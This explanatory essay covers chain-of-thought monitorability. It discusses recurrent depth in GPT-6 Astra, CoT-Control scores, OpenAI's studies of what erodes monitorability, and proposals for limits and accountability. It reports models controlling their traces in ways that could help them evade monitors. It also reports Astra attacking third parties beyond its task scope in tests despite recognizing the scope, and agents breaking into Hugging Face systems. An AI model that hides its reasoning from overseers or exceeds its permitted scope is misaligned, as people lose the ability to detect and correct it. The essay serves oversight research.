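OpenAI tracks the quality of its base models by log-perplexity, the average of −log *p* over the tokens of a text the model has not seen, where *p* is the probability the model gave each token. Lower values are better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability (geometric mean) a model gave the correct next token rose from about 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to about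 40 per cent for GPT-4 and more than 45 per cent for recent models.

The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the published perplexity curve hardly moves between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then falls quickly. On this reading, OpenAI's models improved in those years mainly by learning to reason in writing, while their base models barely got better at predicting text. That kind of progress is good for an overseer who reads reasoning traces, but progress in the base model may not be. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text to measure on.

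### Using the same layers twice

Developers can raise *D* by adding layers or by using the existing ones more than once, which is called recurrent depth. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives an example with four layers. Instead of passing its result from layer 3 up to layer 4, the network sends it back to layer 2, and it does this twice before continuing:

$$1\to2\to3\to2\to3\to2\to3\to4$$

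A model with four layers that runs two of them three times performs eight layers of processing without writing anything in between. In general, a network with *L* layers that runs *m* of them *r* times has a depth of *L* + (*r* − 1)*m*, which here is 4 + 2 × 2 = 8.

OpenAI introduced recurrent depth with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, and it costs less to run because it needs less memory. With two loops, the 1,000-step computation would require at least four written tokens instead of nine, and with ten loops it would require none.

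Astra can often answer fairly easy problems without writing a trace. On harder ones it still writes one, but it is shorter than those of earlier models. Understanding AI also cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a trace were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If Fable completed 20 per cent of a set of tasks this way (odds of 1 to 4), Astra would complete about 68 per cent.

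Developers are likely to limit the number of loops because each one uses computing power that could have generated more tokens. With a fixed amount of computing power, they have to balance the depth of thought per token against the number of tokens. Astral Codex Ten adds that looping lets a network apply the same knowledge again, while a new layer gives it room for more knowledge. Nobody yet knows how to train a model to loop until it has solved a whole problem, whereas models can learn to reason in words from plenty of human writing.

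### Following instructions about the trace

A model could also keep writing long traces but leave out what an overseer needs. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, measures one ability a model would need to do this. It introduces CoT-Control, a collection of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lower-case letters or avoiding certain relevant words. Controllability is the share of traces that follow the instruction. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't keep one word out of its trace on request would probably struggle to keep out a plan.

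OpenAI tested how often 13 reasoning models followed instructions about their reasoning, and no current frontier model scored above 15.4 per cent. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a range from 0.1 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. The same models followed between 37.8 and 69.3 per cent of instructions about their final answers. When told to avoid the word "XOR", GPT-5.2 wrote in its trace that it had already used the word, then used it four more times.

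Six months later the scores were very different. Financial Express reports these figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), all for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes 50 sentences per trace, each with the same independent chance of following the instruction.

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction | Implied rate per sentence |
|---|---|---|
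| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 96.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 99.0% |

A trace fails if even one sentence breaks the rule, so a moderate improvement per sentence can look like a sudden jump in the score. The improvement here is large by either measure, though. On these assumptions, the share of sentences that broke the rule fell from about 8% to 1%.

For the same reason, scores at different lengths aren't comparable. The Decoder reports a score of 0.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking on traces of 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 tokens. At that length, a model that made a mistake in one sentence in 100 would score about 29 per cent instead of 61 per cent.

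### OpenAI's study of November 2026

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, November 10, 2026) studied the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. It used two proxies for monitorability, a model's ability to solve problems without a trace and its ability to control the trace when instructed to. Base models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without a trace, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase a model's control over its trace.

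The study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning traces as developers scale them up. This conclusion is more credible because it comes from a company that relies on such monitoring and has an interest in reporting that it works.

Pachocki and colleagues warn that both proxies are imperfect. A model that can do without a trace may still write a useful one. Following an instruction about lower-case letters is also very different from concealing a purpose without being asked to. According to Inc. Russia's account of the study, greater control does not always make a model better at evading monitors. However, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as reporting that its newest model is better at evading them than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

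The proxies are also related. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, a post about CoT-Control, reports that models control their traces slightly better on easy tasks. Its explanation is that a model can solve these tasks without the trace, so it can change the wording and still reach the answer. If that is right, models that get better at reasoning without a trace will also tend to get better at controlling one, so the two measurements should not count as independent warnings.

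A direct measure, such as the g-mean² that OpenAI uses to score monitors, would avoid some of these problems. But it measures how monitorable a model is on today's tests, while the proxies might warn of a decline before it happens, which is why OpenAI calls controllability a canary. For Astra, at least, the direct evidence agrees with the proxies. The system card, as quoted by Understanding AI, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

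### Does reinforcement learning reduce control or increase it?

In March, OpenAI reported that a model's controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during RLVR. In November, it reported that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. The two findings concern very different training, so they don't necessarily conflict.

The model in the March study was OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, an open model with 7 billion parameters. As the name indicates, its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, as DeepSeek-AI did with R1-Zero, and used mathematics problems. This kind of training does not reward a model for following instructions about its reasoning trace. If the ability to follow them does not help the model get right answers, training can erode it without reducing the reward.

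Unless the comparison held length fixed, longer traces may explain some of the drop. Reinforcement learning on mathematics often lengthens traces, and OpenAI found that longer reasoning lowered controllability in other models. In the calculation above, a model that follows the rule in 96.4 per cent of its sentences scores 16 per cent with 50 sentences but 1.6 per cent with 113, even though it controls each sentence equally well.

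The November study covers OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra according to Inc. Russia. These are much larger, and people use them to write code, operate software and follow detailed instructions, so OpenAI has to train them on far more than mathematics. A model rewarded for following instructions about its output may start to follow instructions about its trace too, because the same weights produce both. The models' final-answer scores suggest they had plenty of this skill to carry over. Model-generated data could have a similar effect if the model learns to imitate traces that follow a particular style or instruction.

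METR (2026) raised scores on CoT-Control by an average of 5.9 percentage points through fine-tuning, which is evidence that the training data matters. The rest of this explanation is a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by training copies of one base model with the same algorithm, some on mathematics alone and some on mathematics mixed with instructions about the output, and comparing their controllability at equal trace lengths.

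On either account, we can't conclude that RLVR inherently protects or destroys monitorability. The March result shows that a correctness reward can make a trace harder for the model to control, but it gives little reason to expect the same from a frontier developer's whole training programme.

### The dispute over Astra

News of Astra's architecture alarmed many safety researchers. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that stays in a network's own vectors and never becomes words.

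Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Astral Codex Ten explains the reasoning behind this with invented figures. In its example, GPT-4 has 120 layers and Astra's loops bring it to the equivalent of 180. Developers have been adding layers for years, and hardly anyone objected on safety grounds. If 180 ordinary layers would have been acceptable, the looped equivalent should be too, because the necessity argument depends on how far a model can compute before it has to write, regardless of how the developer built that depth.

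This is a good reason to think Astra still needs a trace, but a weaker reason to think overseers have lost nothing. Depth limits how many steps in a row a model can take without writing anything, but what it achieves within that limit also depends on how good it is, and Astra's odds of solving problems without a trace rose a great deal. Doubling the depth can also matter by itself, because a model with a depth of 100 has to write something during a 150-step task and a model with a depth of 200 does not. Whether that is dangerous depends on how many harmful tasks fall in this range, which nobody has measured.

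Three former OpenAI researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, write in an open letter quoted by Understanding AI that monitorability is already degrading. They say companies should not proceed with developments that reduce it further for as long as they rely on it for safety. They worry less about Astra's modest looping than about later models, because if some looping makes a model better and cheaper, developers will be tempted to use more. OpenAI dismissed the three around the start of October 2026. They believe they were dismissed because of their warnings, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns.

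Pachocki has warned against a race toward AI models that cannot be monitored, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). At Astra's launch, he said that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). He and the three researchers all helped write the 2025 paper on monitorability, and Korbak is also an author of both of OpenAI's 2026 studies of controllability.

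Their proposals are closer than the dispute suggests. Taken literally, the letter covers better pretraining as well as recurrent depth, because better pretraining also reduces monitorability if better base models reason more without a trace, as the November study found. Pachocki has proposed limits on this. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, developers would agree on thresholds, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they reached a milestone such as a successor to monitoring the trace.

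The letter and Pachocki differ mainly on timing. The letter asks each company not to give up any more monitorability now, while Pachocki wants a common standard that would also bind competitors. A company that stops alone may lose customers to a rival whose models are just as hard to monitor. But until the companies agree on a standard, his proposal doesn't prevent OpenAI from adding more loops. A measured limit on what models can do without a written reasoning trace would answer the critics better than a limit on depth alone, since depth is only one cause of lost monitorability.

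The 2025 paper recommends that developers weigh monitorability in training and deployment decisions, for example by preferring an earlier checkpoint if monitorability declines. It also says that a developer might accept a small loss of monitorability for a large gain in alignment. Neither side has shown that recurrent depth brings such a gain. The advantages Understanding AI describes are in capability and cost.

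### The price of writing more

Developers can make reasoning easier to monitor by replacing a larger, terser model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. Guan and colleagues call the extra computation this takes the monitorability tax. The computation needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the model's number of parameters. In an invented example, a model with 40 billion parameters solves a problem in 1,500 tokens, and one with 10 billion solves it in 8,000. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives 60 trillion for the larger model and 80 trillion for the smaller. The smaller model therefore uses a third more computation in total, despite using less per token, and gives an overseer more than five times as much text. The user may also wait longer, because a model writes its tokens one after another.

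A bank that wants to audit an agent with access to its accounts can easily justify using a third more computation. But for a company that answers millions of routine questions, longer reasoning can mean higher costs and slower answers, according to Inc. Russia. Commercial demands therefore add to the pressure from research into smarter models to write less. Korbak and colleagues mention one result, a penalty on the length of the trace, which might lead a model to skip steps that an overseer needs.

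Developers could also train models to write more informatively. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) applied their reward for informative traces to three models whose traces had become less monitorable, one of them through training that compressed its reasoning. Monitorability improved in all three. Such training can make a model more likely to write useful traces, but it cannot make the model need to write them again. A model that has learned to write out steps it doesn't need could stop doing so after later training without becoming less accurate.

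### Accountability

Overseers also need readable reasoning after something has gone wrong. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers should not sacrifice scrutability for capability. They begin with an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Understanding AI points out that much of what the public knows about the incident comes from the agents' traces.

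Logs of an agent's commands can show what it did, but they are less useful for telling whether it misunderstood its instructions or understood and ignored them. Those two failures need different remedies. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated networks, the model completed an attack on a third party outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of the runs. According to Financial Express, its reasoning trace often showed that it had recognized the scope and gone ahead anyway. Without the trace, an investigator might have blamed unclear instructions.

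That explanation would have been partly right. When the institute stated that everything not listed was out of scope, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The trace alone would therefore have given the investigator an incomplete explanation, and experiments with planted hints show that traces can omit what changed a model's behaviour. An investigator should treat a trace as evidence to check against the logs and further tests.

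Accountability also requires that people outside the company can check whether traces are still worth reading. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish monitorability results with each model, and Constantin reports that under the EU's code of practice, developers file these results with the EU's AI Office. Davies and Bearman propose four indicators: how natural the trace's language is, how faithful the trace is, how much misconduct a monitor detects, and how much the trace adds to what the monitor could detect without it. They also want third parties to have access to traces. When they audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, none disclosed all four indicators.
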